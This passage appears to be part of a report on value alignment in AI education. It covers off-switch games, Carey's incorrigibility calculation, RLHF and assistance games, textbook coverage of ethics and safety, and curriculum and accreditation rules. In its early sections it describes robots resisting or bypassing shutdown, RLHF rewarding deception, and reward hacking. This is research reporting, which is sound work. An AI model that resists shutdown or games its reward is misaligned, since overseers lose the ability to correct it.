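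Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that designers can make a robot too uncertain. In their simulations, a robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. A more uncertain robot waited more readily but proposed worse plans, and the loss grew with the number of plans it had to choose from.

### When the robot's model is wrong

All these calculations use the robot's own probabilities, and a programmer has to supply the ones it starts with, called its prior. Neth considers this the central weakness. The approach is meant to spare designers from writing a correct objective, but if people's signals can mislead, designers need a correct prior instead, which may be just as hard to write. He adapts an example from *Human Compatible* in which a machine considers a cure for climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine starts out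 confident enough that people will approve, and allows for some error in their answers, it may go ahead without asking.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculated the effect of a single programming error. His robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds. In 10% of cases a programmer has reversed a sign, and the robot calculates 54 instead of −50. The faulty robot always takes the risky action, and it ignores an order to shut down because it expects a higher payoff from continuing. It loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, and no strategy the person could follow makes up for that. If designers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can earn 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will bypass the switch if it can find a way to, and the losses return. Carey concluded that the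 theorems do not replace a working shutdown button.

One reply comes from Russell's own group. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots with incomplete or overcomplicated models of what people care about. Robots whose models left something out obeyed less than they should have, while those that allowed for irrelevant extras obeyed more. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many possible preferences rather than too few. They also suggest a way to detect a model with something missing. Under one way of estimating preferences, a robot should follow almost any first order, so a robot that keeps finding first orders senseless probably has such a model and should become more obedient. This helps with missing preferences, but not with Carey's reversed sign.

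Neth also questions whether a robot would value the information. The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that is certain to update its probabilities correctly. But exact updating often takes more computation than any real machine can do, and agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes do better by avoiding information. An agent that values information may still disobey. With Neth's narrower margin and a 2% error rate, the robot could receive Harriet's veto, treat it as a mistake and book the hotel anyway.

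### A robot that has learned enough

As a robot learns from people, it becomes less uncertain about what they want and has less reason to defer to them. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, obedience fell over time until the robot followed only the orders that were best for the person. They consider this desirable in the long run, since a robot that obeys every order can do no better than the person giving them. But they accept that robots' models of people will contain mistakes in practice, so they recommend that for now robots "err on the side of obedience".

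Russell answered, according to Skeptic's report of a 2022 interview, that a machine will always be uncertain about human objectives. That is plausible for human preferences as a whole, which are numerous and keep changing. It is less reassuring for a particular decision, because the robot in the hotel example only needs to be sure of the person's preference about that hotel.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that a robot with sources of information other than the switch might disable it, learn what it needs to know from those sources and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside well-judged uncertainty and a reasonably rational person.

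### Inconsistent and conflicting people

In chapter 27 Russell and Norvig discuss two difficulties that people pose for these models. It is hard to infer people's preferences from their choices, because the mind that turns preferences into choices is complicated. People may also lack consistent preferences, individually or as a group.

Suppose the hotel is worth +20 to Harriet and −30 to the employer who pays for it. Russell's slides cite the economist John Harsanyi's result that, if people share the same beliefs, any policy that can't be changed to help one of them without hurting another maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If Harriet's weight is w and the employer's is 1 − w, the booking is worth 20w − 30(1 − w), which is positive only if w is above 0.6. The result doesn't determine what w should be. Russell lists such conflicts among the open problems, along with preferences that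 change over time. A machine scored on satisfying people might do well by making them easier to satisfy, and Neth notes that an off switch would not solve that problem.

### The chapters that still assume a known objective

Russell and Norvig themselves list the four chapters named so far as exceptions, and the contents of the book's US version show how little of the technical material these exceptions affect. Chapter 3 covers finding efficient routes to a stated goal, chapter 5 covers games whose rules determine the winner, chapter 11 covers planning towards goals the user has written down, and chapter 17 covers decisions over time with known rewards. Even in chapter 16, six sections on decisions with a stated utility function come before the one on unknown preferences. In chapter 22, inverse reinforcement learning comes after five sections on learning from rewards that someone has already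 specified.

Students need much of that material anyway. An assistance game reduces to a planning problem covered in chapter 17, and the section on the value of information comes just before the discussion of the off switch. Russell also treats a fully known objective as a special case of the new approach, so the older methods remain correct in that case.

### How language models are trained

Companies already train language models on human preferences, which may look like the new approach in use. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, over many pairs. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), so if A scores two points higher, about 88% would choose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same curve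 for a person who makes mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) classify both RLHF and a variant that skips the separate reward model as forms of inverse reinforcement learning.

The resemblance is strongest in that first stage. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to score well on it while staying close to its earlier behaviour. The language model is now optimising a fixed objective, as in the textbook's older chapters. For mathematics, developers often replace the learned reward with a rule that checks the final answer, which is even closer to a known objective.

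*AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues including Russell, argues that the difference between RLHF and assistance games matters in practice. RLHF may reward deception, because the people who rate answers can be fooled. It also rewards single replies that people rate highly, which discourages a model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the score depends on what the user actually wants, so asking can raise the score.

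Researchers had previously solved such games only in toy settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because wrong guesses lowered its score. The team's system predicts both the plan and the person's next move, then searches for useful actions. With a simulated builder, it placed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper placed about 3%.

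Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. If a player knocked a block off a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other excess blocks. These results show that the method can work beyond toy problems, but a house has a definite plan, unlike most of what people want. The team also did not test a full RLHF system, which was hard to adapt to the game. They only outline a version for language models, in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it.

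The off-switch argument would not automatically apply to a language model. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the argument applies only to a system already trying to maximise a person's utility, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. *The Veto Variable* describes a more direct method, which it attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, of rewarding deference in training and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. A model trained that way might accept correction without assigning any probabilities to what its users might want.

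## How other general AI and machine learning textbooks changed

Russell and Norvig's textbook may have changed only because Russell changed his mind. Comparing it with other books can show how unusual the change was. The closest match is *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, another general introduction built around agents that perceive and act. Its three editions (2010, 2017 and 2023) are free online in full, so anyone can compare their wording. The book moved in much the same direction as Russell and Norvig's, over roughly the same years. Machine learning textbooks varied far more, and one of the best-known from 2024 has no section on ethics.

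### Poole and Mackworth in 2010 and 2017

The 2010 edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook covers ethics in one section of the last chapter, *Social and Ethical Consequences*. The section is roughly 1,500 words long, and Poole and Mackworth admit that they can only "skim the surface". They spend much of it on benefits. Self-driving cars, for example, could reduce the 1.2 million deaths a year on the world's roads and let elderly and disabled people get around on their own. They write that the same technology might lead to robot tanks and automated warfare, but describe these as "so far, only the nightmares of science fiction".

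Poole and Mackworth then ask whether people can trust robots, whether robots should have rights and what rules robots should follow. They start from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which say that a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. They point out that Asimov's plots mostly come from a gap between what people intend and what the robot does. This closely resembles the problem of a misspecified objective, but in this section they connect it with fiction and not with the rewards and utilities in their earlier chapters.

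The 2010 section contains nothing on unfair treatment of groups or on value alignment. Its discussion of catastrophe mentions a popular fear of rebellious robots and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called unsuccessfully for a moratorium on robotics, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Russell and Norvig's 2010 edition has several pages on how AI might end the human race.

In 2017 the section was still in the last chapter but nearly twice as long. Poole and Mackworth kept most of the old text, including the parts on Asimov and Joy, and updated some of it. They wrote that automated warfare, once a nightmare from fiction, was becoming a reality that people had to confront.

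They also added the subjects missing from the 2010 edition. On fairness, they consider a face classifier whose secret training images contain a bias. The classifier will reproduce the bias, and inspecting its weights won't reveal the problem or how to correct it. On alignment, they suggest that an agent could use inverse reinforcement learning to learn a user's values and then align itself with those values. They give this idea only a couple of sentences, but published it three years before Russell and Norvig put value alignment in their first chapter.

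The new text also discusses the "singularity", the point at which computers can create more powerful computers without people. Poole and Mackworth call it "not implausible". They argue that a corporation with computers is more intelligent than any one computer, so corporations might reach the singularity first and act with no effective human oversight. The longest addition is about jobs and inequality, with proposals such as a universal basic income and a wealth tax.

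By 2017, a student who finished the book would have read about fairness, alignment and catastrophic risk, each in a paragraph or less. Poole and Mackworth introduced the biased classifier by saying that many concerns about AI safety "come down to issues of trust". They thus grouped fairness with safety, though researchers mostly studied the two separately.

### The 2023 edition

The third edition has a new chapter called *The Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Its sections on human-centred AI and ethics are together about as long as the whole closing section of the 2017 edition. The chapter also covers bias, governance and regulation. Poole and Mackworth also added a social impact section to each chapter. They explain in the *Preface* that, with AI in wider use, it is "imperative that all AI researchers and practitioners understand" its possible effects on society.

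The sections in the technical chapters may matter more than the new chapter, which is still near the back. In the reinforcement learning chapter, *Social Impact* goes through five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*:

- **Side effects:** a delivery robot told only to be quick may spill coffee on the carpet or run over a cat.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that should leave no mail undelivered could put all the mail in the garbage, and one that should leave no task unfulfilled could hide so that nobody can give it a new task.
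- **Oversight:** a person can't watch a deployed robot all the time to correct it.
- **Exploration:** a robot that learns by trial and error may throw coffee at someone before it finds out that this earns a negative reward.
- **Changed conditions:** the world in which a robot works will differ from the one in which it trained.

The authors also include a version of Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner example. Students therefore learn about reward hacking in the same chapter as the algorithms that can produce it. But the section is short and describes the problems without teaching methods for solving them.

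The chapter on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, has perhaps the book's best example of how fairness and alignment can overlap. A healthcare system wanted to find patients who needed extra care, so it used a model that predicted what each patient would cost. If the system has historically spent $5,000 a year on patients like one person and $3,000 on patients like another, a model that predicts costs perfectly will put the first ahead, even if both are equally ill. In the real case, less money had gone to black patients, so the model recommended less care for them than for white patients with the same symptoms, even though race was not an input. Researchers worked with the model's designers to choose a better target for the model to predict, and the new models were much fairer.

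The case therefore involves both an old inequality and a misspecified objective. Students need to know what a training target is to follow the case, which is a good reason to put it in a technical chapter.

In the *Social Impact* section of their deep learning chapter, Poole and Mackworth discuss derogatory language in the training data of language models, the energy needed to train them and the use of generated text for misinformation. They also warn that systems learn to optimise a score that may differ from what the user wants. The section covers benefits too, such as programs that can predict the structure of proteins in an hour or two, a task that used to take months and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

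The new chapter's section *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* mentions alignment by name. In it, Poole and Mackworth describe Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips and which uses up everything people need to survive. They word this cautiously, calling the experiment "seemingly absurd" and writing that it "purports to show" a threat to humanity. They consider systems that make life-or-death decisions without meaningful human oversight a more immediate threat, and they also discuss less dramatic decisions about mortgages and job offers. They mention RLHF as one proposed way to give a system human values.

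The section called *Ethics* gives students more material than the 2010 edition did. It introduces three families of ethical theory, distinguishes ethics for the people who build AI from ethics for the systems themselves, and discusses whether an AI system could ever deserve moral treatment. It also includes a calculation about facial recognition. A phone's face unlock may accept the wrong person only once in 10 million tries. At the same error rate, about 800 people in a database of all 8 billion people on Earth would match any given face. A system that is safe for unlocking a phone could therefore identify hundreds of innocent people in a police search.

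Poole and Mackworth quote a critic who calls ethical principles "useless", and also cite a defence of them. In their lecture slides, *Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they tell students that ethical codes are necessary but not sufficient, and then discuss legislation.

Poole and Mackworth discussed social questions throughout their book but gave alignment a smaller role than Russell and Norvig did, and they announced no comparable change to the framework in their preface.

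### Books with other records

In 2002, George Luger of the University of New Mexico published the fourth edition of his general AI textbook. His preface, *Welcome to the Fourth Edition!*, describes the book chapter by chapter. The last chapter covers the nature of intelligence, the limits of AI and its "exciting future". Luger mentions philosophy, psychology and neurophysiology, but no ethical or safety topic. Russell and Norvig added their section on ethics and risk a year later.

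Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* is the standard introduction to its subject. The 1998 edition has no chapter or section on ethics or safety, but it explains how a badly chosen reward can produce unwanted behavior. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that earns points for taking pieces may learn to take them even if it loses the game. Like Russell and Norvig's vacuum example, this is advice about good engineering.

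In the 2018 edition of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto added a final chapter on open problems, with a section on designing rewards. They end the book by discussing the future of AI and the safety of reinforcement learning. There they cite Bostrom and describe Norbert Wiener's retelling of "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. They focus on systems that pursue the wrong reward, and leave out most of AI ethics, including any section on fairness.

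*Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, covers topics from linear algebra to models that generate images. None of its 20 chapters is about ethics, fairness or safety. Bengio later became one of the best-known researchers speaking about the risks of advanced AI.

The sharpest contrast is between two deep learning textbooks published within weeks of each other at the end of 2023. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* has a section on ethics in its introduction and a closing chapter, *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023), which Prince wrote with the philosopher Travis LaCroix. The chapter covers algorithmic bias, value alignment, privacy, military uses, fraud and environmental costs. LaCroix and Prince say they want to start conversations, not advise readers on how to be more ethical. The chapter has no section on existential risk, though Prince discusses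 it briefly in the introduction.

The other book, Christopher and Hugh Bishop's *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts*, is dated 2024. It also has about 20 chapters and covers many of the same methods, but none of its chapters or sections is about ethics, fairness or safety.

A newer general textbook, by the human–computer interaction researcher Alan Dix, has a chapter called *Philosophical, ethical and social issues*. Its glossary terms include DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that became widely known in early 2025, so the text is probably from that year or later. Dix starts with the limits of AI, the Chinese room, creativity and consciousness, then moves on to responsibility, work and the power of large companies. That order resembles Russell and Norvig's in 2003. The chapter's glossary terms also include bias, autonomous weapons and COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will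 reoffend, but not alignment or existential risk.

| Book | Year | Where ethics or safety appears | Fairness | Alignment | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sutton and Barto, 1st edition | 1998 | No section | No | Only as advice on rewards | No |
| Luger, 4th edition | 2002 | None named in the preface | None named | None named | None named |
| Poole and Mackworth, 1st edition | 2010 | Section in the last chapter | No | No | Mentioned |
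| Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville | 2016 | No section | No section | No section | No section |
| Poole and Mackworth, 2nd edition | 2017 | Section in the last chapter | One paragraph | A couple of sentences | One paragraph |
| Sutton and Barto, 2nd edition | 2018 | Last chapter | No section | Yes, as reward design | Brief |
| Poole and Mackworth, 3rd edition | 2023 | Own chapter, and a section in each chapter | Yes | Yes | One paragraph |
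| Prince | 2023 | Introduction and last chapter | Yes | Yes | Brief |
| Bishop and Bishop | 2024 | No section | No section | No section | No section |
| Dix | About 2025 | Chapter 23 | Bias | Not in contents or glossary terms | Not in contents or glossary terms |

A contents list can leave out a good deal, so a textbook with no section on safety or ethics may still discuss them. A chapter on classification, for instance, could easily include an example about a biased dataset.

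### Why the books differ

Publication date explains part of the pattern. Both books in the table with two or more editions gave ethics or safety more space in later editions, as did Russell and Norvig. Between 2010 and 2017, deep learning made AI far more useful, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and researchers documented bias in deployed systems. Poole and Mackworth's preface attributes their change to the growing use of AI, which fits this account. But publication date can't explain why Prince has a chapter on ethics and Bishop and Bishop have none.

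The authors' interests help explain that case. Prince chose a philosopher, LaCroix, as co-author for his closing chapter, and LaCroix later wrote a book on the subject. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025) treats bias, fairness and transparency as instances of the alignment problem, according to the publisher's description. Mackworth had also written about the dangers of AI before his textbook first appeared in 2010, and that edition cites his 2009 work in *References and Further Reading*. But it included only a short section on the subject, which became a chapter 13 years later, probably in part because of changes in the wider world.

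There is less evidence that publishers asked for the change. Pearson imprints published Luger's book and Russell and Norvig's within about a year of each other, and only one had a section on ethics. MIT Press published Goodfellow and colleagues' book in 2016 and Prince's in 2023. Publishers may still pass on what instructors want. Poole and Mackworth say feedback from instructors shaped how they reorganised their third edition, but they don't attribute the social impact sections to it.

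Official curriculum advice could also have created demand. CS2023 has a core unit on the applications and social impact of AI, for which *AI Toolkit* (2025) lists a suggested three hours of teaching. The final guidelines appeared after Poole and Mackworth's and Prince's books, so they can't have prompted those chapters, although drafts circulated earlier. The guidelines are more likely to affect the next editions.

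Some authors may also think that ethics belongs in another course, which would explain why books that survey the whole of AI tend to include it, while books on one family of methods often don't. Courses on fairness have their own reading. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) found that the most common main texts in the syllabi it examined were *Weapons of Math Destruction* and *Fairness and Machine Learning*, though only four courses used the first and three the second.

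The argument that textbooks could leave ethics to dedicated courses was harder to make for older books. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) noted that universities had still taught only a few courses on AI ethics, including ones at Stanford and the University of Kentucky. An author who left the subject out in 2002 was mostly leaving it to general courses on computing and society, whose instructors might know little about machine learning.

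The lecturers of a machine learning course at VU Amsterdam reject the division of labour. They tell students in their lecture on social impact that only the people who build these systems have all the knowledge needed to understand the possible harm, and that they must be able to explain it to others. But the lecturers include a topic only if it is relevant to machine learning, however strongly they feel about it. The healthcare model clearly belongs in a technical course by that test, while Poole and Mackworth's pages on basic income probably belong elsewhere.

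These explanations are hard to separate with so few books. The table has ten editions of seven books, all in English, chosen because they are well known or make a useful contrast. The share that covers alignment is therefore not a reliable estimate for textbooks in general. It also gives each book equal weight, though one may reach a thousand universities and another a few dozen. An instructor who assigns Bishop and Bishop may still spend a week on fairness with other readings.

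The two general textbooks were also not written independently. Poole and Mackworth's 2023 edition cites Russell's *Human Compatible* on how to design AI that respects human values, and it takes its list of safety problems from a widely read paper. The textbooks may therefore agree partly because of Russell's influence and partly because their authors reached the same view separately.

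## What curriculum guidelines and accreditation rules require

Committees take years to write curriculum guidelines and accreditation rules, while textbook authors can change their books as they like. In 2013 a department could follow the main guidelines for computer science without teaching any AI. The 2023 edition put AI in the core for every graduate, with fairness, privacy and human oversight among its topics. By the summer of 2026 the accreditor ABET needed one more vote to adopt its first criteria for AI degrees. Neither the AI topics in the 2023 guidelines nor ABET's criteria mention value alignment or catastrophic risk.

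### The guidelines up to 2013

ACM's first guideline, in 1968, classified the subject areas and courses of a new discipline. The 1978 edition divided courses into core and elective. *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, the full report of the CS2023 task force (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), describes the 2001 edition as the first to cover only computer science. Computer engineering and software engineering got their own guidelines.

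The core still grew, from 280 classroom hours in 2001 to 290 in 2008 and 308 in 2013. Each extra hour leaves a department less time for everything else, and this affects small departments most.

The task force for the 2013 edition, CS2013, began work in 2010. In its first draft, in February 2012, it sorted important topics into two tiers to keep a central core but allow some flexibility, according to Grinnell College's account. In the final version, a department should cover all 165 hours of Tier 1 and at least 80% of the 143 hours of Tier 2. When the guidelines came out, the IEEE Computer Society (2014) highlighted new material on security, parallel computing and platform-based applications. It did not mention AI, which CS2013 called "Intelligent Systems".

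### Whether CS2013 gave AI any core hours

| Area | CS2013, Tier 1 | CS2013, Tier 2 | CS2023, core for every graduate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Society, ethics and the profession | 11 | 5 | 18 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 37 | 4 | 55 |
| Security | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| All areas | 165 | 143 | 270 |

CS2013 gave AI 10 core hours. ACM's *AI*, a web page that reproduces the 2013 text, lists them as "10 Core-Tier2 hours" in the heading for Intelligent Systems, and both tiers were part of the core. Four of those hours were for basic search strategies and one was for fundamental issues. The claim that CS2013 gave AI no core hours, still made in 2026, is wrong as worded and probably comes from the zero in the first row of the table.

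In practice, though, the claim is close to the truth. A department that covered 80% of Tier 2 could leave out 28.6 of the tier's 143 hours. If the 80% applied to Tier 2 as a whole, as Kumar and colleagues describe the rule, those 28.6 hours could include all ten hours of AI. So although CS2013 gave AI core hours, it didn't guarantee that graduates had taken any of them.

Ethics had a stronger position than AI in 2013, since 11 of the 16 hours in the CS2013 chapter *Social Issues and Professional Practice* were in Tier 1. The chapter divided its hours among seven subjects, including intellectual property, privacy, communication and sustainability. Professional ethics got four hours, two in each tier. A degree that fully followed the guidelines therefore had to include some computing ethics, but lecturers decided whether to discuss the ethics of AI.

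CS2023 replaced the tiers with a smaller core that every programme should cover in full, plus further topics for departments that want to specialise. AI's core hours rose only from 10 to 12 but, more importantly, the number a department couldn't skip rose from zero to 12. There are 18 more hours of AI for specialists. Students should also get four related hours counted under other areas, three on search under algorithms and one on probability under mathematics.

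Twelve hours is still not much. It is 4.4% of the core and less than a third of a typical 40-hour course.

### Three hours on applications and society

CS2023 divides AI into twelve units, but only five have core hours. Machine learning gets four hours, search and fundamental issues get two each, and knowledge representation gets one. The remaining three go to a unit called "Applications and Societal Impact", which therefore takes up a quarter of the core time for AI. It has three groups of topics:

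- at least one application of AI in a field such as medicine or education, covering how to frame the problem, prepare the data, look for bias and assess the effects on society
- an overview of systems that generate text and images, with their uses and shortcomings
- an overview of ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy and training data, human autonomy and oversight, and sustainability

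If a lecturer gave each group an hour, the six subjects in the last group would get ten minutes each, enough to define a fairness criterion but probably not to work through a case like the clinic scheduler, where a system can meet one criterion and fail another. Departments that specialise in AI get another three hours for a second application, an introduction to how generative models work, and "analysis and discussion" of subjects that the core only surveys.

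The unit has three learning outcomes. Students should be able to design an AI solution for a real problem, analyse the societal impact of a real application, and describe how generative models fail and how this affects their use. The second outcome, which lists ethics, fairness, bias, trust and explainability, is fairly demanding because students can't meet it just by reciting a definition of fairness. But Kumar and colleagues call all the outcomes "illustrative", so a department can replace them.

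The machine learning unit also has a core topic on ethics. It covers bias in data, algorithms and evaluation, along with "unintended consequences", and it calls for real cases. The healthcare model in Poole and Mackworth's textbook, which predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, would be a suitable case.

Kumar and colleagues advise lecturers to teach these subjects together with the technical methods instead of in a separate session. Their example is a class that applies decision trees to land-use decisions and then discusses the social and environmental effects. A good argument for this approach is that students can see which technical choice caused which problem. But it also makes the ethics teaching harder for outsiders to observe, because a syllabus may list that class only as "decision trees".

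### Ethics in the other areas

CS2023 has a separate area called "Society, Ethics, and the Profession", with 18 core hours, two more than its predecessor had in 2013. The area's eleven units still include communication, intellectual property and the history of computing, so the ethics of AI shares those hours with many other topics.

In a bigger change, the task force tried to add a unit on these issues to every other area. Kumar and colleagues write that computer science "can no longer ignore or treat as incidental" its social and ethical side. The contents list shows such a unit in 12 of the 16 other areas, from algorithms to operating systems. Mathematics, networking, parallel computing and software engineering don't have one, although ethical questions may well come up elsewhere in them.

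Most of these units have no core hours of their own. The task force generally assigned core topics and hours for ethics only to the separate ethics area, so that departments could decide which courses should cover them. A department can teach all 18 hours in one course on computing and society or spread them over ten technical courses. In AI, however, the unit on societal impact has its own core topics and three core hours.

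### Why the task force made these changes

Kumar and colleagues say they dropped the name "Intelligent Systems" from the curriculum because "artificial intelligence" had become the usual term inside and outside the field. They gave neural networks more emphasis and symbolic methods slightly less, to reflect recent advances. They also wanted every student to have basic AI literacy, because AI is now connected to so many other areas of computing.

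In discussing society, the guidelines point out that AI systems already evaluate job applicants, detect medical conditions and influence prison sentences. These existing uses naturally raise questions about bias and explanation, which may be part of the reason the unit has a topic on fairness but none on what a much more capable system might do with the wrong objective.

Timing may also have mattered. The first draft came out in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, and the task force added large language models before publishing the final version in January 2024. It expected the field to keep changing quickly and told lecturers that it was "imperative" to follow new advances and consider whether to teach them, so a lecturer who now adds a class on alignment is following its advice.

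In the summer of 2023, the task force also asked educators which core topics every graduate must know, and 182 educators from 30 countries filled out 70 surveys. The committees used the answers to revise their lists. The surveys are reasonable evidence of what lecturers considered essential, but they can't show whether lecturers had the time or knowledge to teach it.

Few outside experts formally reviewed the AI area, the section whose public importance had changed most. The task force invited one outside reviewer for the first draft, who apparently sent no review, and ten for the second, of whom two sent reviews. The area on introductory software development got ten reviews over the same two rounds. Anyone could comment on the drafts, so the AI committee probably heard from more people than these formal reviewers.

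### The problem for small departments

Liberal arts colleges and other small institutions have long had difficulty with such guidelines. At 40 hours per course, the 270 core hours fill 6.75 courses. A college that requires eight computer science courses has 320 hours, so the core leaves 50 hours, or just over one course, for everything else. Some colleges can free up time by moving the 55 hours of mathematics to another department. But an hour for a new topic such as AI ethics still has to be taken from another topic, and the college may have nobody who specialises in AI.

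Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their report includes an article on the guidelines from a liberal arts perspective. Their main response was to cut the core from 308 hours to 270 and let each department choose which topics to cover further. They compare the result to a sunflower, with a common centre and petals that differ between colleges. AI gained hours even as the core shrank, so the task force clearly gave it priority. Even so, a small college can follow CS2023 exactly without offering an AI course, as long as it teaches 12 hours of AI, three of them on applications and society.

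### What ABET requires of every computing degree

ABET lists fewer topics in its rules than the guidelines do, and it measures time in credit hours. An American course usually carries three credits, which means about three hours of class a week for a semester. ABET's general criteria for bachelor's degrees contain two requirements about ethics and society.

Outcome 4 of ABET's five student outcomes, the abilities that graduates should have, is that graduates know their professional responsibilities and can apply "legal and ethical principles" when they make decisions at work. ABET also requires programs to cover "Local and global impacts of computing solutions on individuals, organizations, and society." Two-year and master's degrees have the same outcome and required topic. Neither mentions AI, though both could easily cover it.

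Degrees called "computer science" must also include at least 40 credit hours of the subject, or about 13 courses. The criteria list algorithms, theory, programming languages, software development, computer architecture, databases, networking, operating systems and parallel computing. They don't list AI, so for 2026–27 a university can get accreditation for a computer science degree that doesn't include it. ABET requires almost twice as many computer science courses as the CS2023 core would fill, but CS2023 goes into much more detail about what students should learn.

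### Fairness in data science degrees

Data science degrees have stricter rules on ethics. Their coursework must cover "Data ethics including legitimate use and algorithmic fairness" and governance, which includes privacy, security and stewardship.

ABET's criteria list six stages of a data science project, from acquiring data to communicating results, and then list concepts that "span and are applied to" all the stages, including data ethics. A single lecture on fairness in the last week would be hard to reconcile with that wording. Students should presumably consider whether the data they collect represent everyone affected, and compare error rates between groups when they test the model. Still, the criteria set no minimum time for ethics and don't specify which fairness criteria students should learn.

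### The first criteria for AI degrees

In October 2024 ABET put CSAB in charge of criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning. CSAB had a draft within a year. The Computing Area Delegation, which has the final vote on computing criteria, released it on 24 October 2025, according to ABET's *Proposed Changes*. The public could comment until 15 June 2026.

The draft required at least 42 credit hours of AI coursework, or about 14 courses. The last of its seven fundamental topics was "Ethics and responsible AI", after the foundations of AI, programming and algorithms, data and knowledge engineering, machine learning, the design of AI solutions, and system architecture. Students also had to take advanced topics and study at least one field in which people use AI.

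ABET's computing commission approved a revised text in July 2026. A comparison of the two versions that CSAB published shows several changes:

| Part of the criteria | October 2025 draft | July 2026 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic on ethics | "Ethics and responsible AI" | "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" |
| What graduates can do with AI solutions | Design and implement them | Design, implement and evaluate them |
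| What counts towards the 42 credit hours | AI coursework | AI and computing coursework |
| System architecture | Architecture and infrastructure | Also the operation of AI systems, and workflows |
| Major project | Required | Not listed |
| Mathematics and statistics | 9 credit hours, including data visualisation | 9 credit hours, without data visualisation |

The project requirement probably disappeared because a new general rule, in force from fall 2026, already requires a project in every bachelor's degree in computing. Adding "evaluate" could matter more for safety than changing the ethics topic, because students who have to evaluate a system may ask whether it does what people wanted, as well as whether it scores well. But measuring accuracy on a test set also counts as evaluation, and the criteria let universities choose how students evaluate systems.

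"Secure" is a substantive addition, but security and safety are different subjects. A secure system resists attackers who try to steal its data, corrupt its training or trick it into breaking its rules. The clinic's scheduler could be secure and still push complicated cases to the back of the queue, because the problem is in its objective.

CSAB (2026) expected the Computing Area Delegation to give final approval on 6 November 2026. By early December neither ABET nor CSAB seemed to have announced the result, so the July text is the latest known version but may not be final. If the delegation approved that text, it takes effect in fall 2027, and reviewers will first apply it in the 2027–28 cycle. The process would then have taken about three years from the choice of CSAB to the first reviews.

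### Responsible use of AI in all computing degrees

A separate CSAB proposal would affect far more students because it would apply to every accredited computing degree. The existing criteria require students to learn the techniques, skills and tools "necessary for computing practice." The proposal would add "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to that item.

This would be the first mention of AI in the general criteria, but it would appear in the item on tools rather than the one on the effects of computing on society. This probably means that students should learn to use AI responsibly in their own work, for example by checking code that a language model has written and keeping confidential data out of prompts. A programme could meet that requirement without teaching anything about building fair or safe AI systems.

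The same package would define "professional responsibilities", a currently undefined phrase in outcome 4, to cover obligations to "individuals, organizations, society, and the environment", as set out in established codes of ethics. This would give departments a firmer basis for assessing the outcome, but would also make it depend on what those codes cover. CSAB also proposed changes to the criteria for computer science degrees, but the revised criteria still wouldn't name AI as a topic.

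The commission approved the proposals in July 2026, but only for a year of comment, and that depended on the November vote. CSAB (2026) expects a final decision at ABET's fall 2027 meeting.

### Topics and hours missing from the documents

| Document | Fairness | Alignment or catastrophic risk | Minimum time for ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CS2023, AI area | Named | Not named | 3 hours, shared with applications and generative models |
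| ABET, all computing degrees | Not named | Not named | None |
| ABET, data science degrees | Named | Not named | None |
| ABET, AI degrees (July 2026) | Not named | Not named | None |

The lack of a minimum for ethics matters most for AI degrees. The July text reserves 9 credit hours for mathematics and statistics and 42 for AI and computing, and ethics must fit within the 42. A university could require two full courses on responsible AI or give only two lectures, and in either case argue that it covers the topic.

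Lecturers can teach alignment within CS2023. Its core topics include agents that act on goals or utilities, human oversight, and "underspecified or ill-posed problems". Its optional topics include objective functions, preferences and inverse reinforcement learning, but it doesn't connect these topics to each other. A student can learn what a utility-based agent is in the unit on fundamental issues, and discuss ethics in the unit on society, without considering what happens if someone gives the agent the wrong utility function. Russell and Norvig's fourth edition covers that problem in its first few pages. Autonomous weapons and human control of robots also appear in CS2023, but only as optional topics in robotics.

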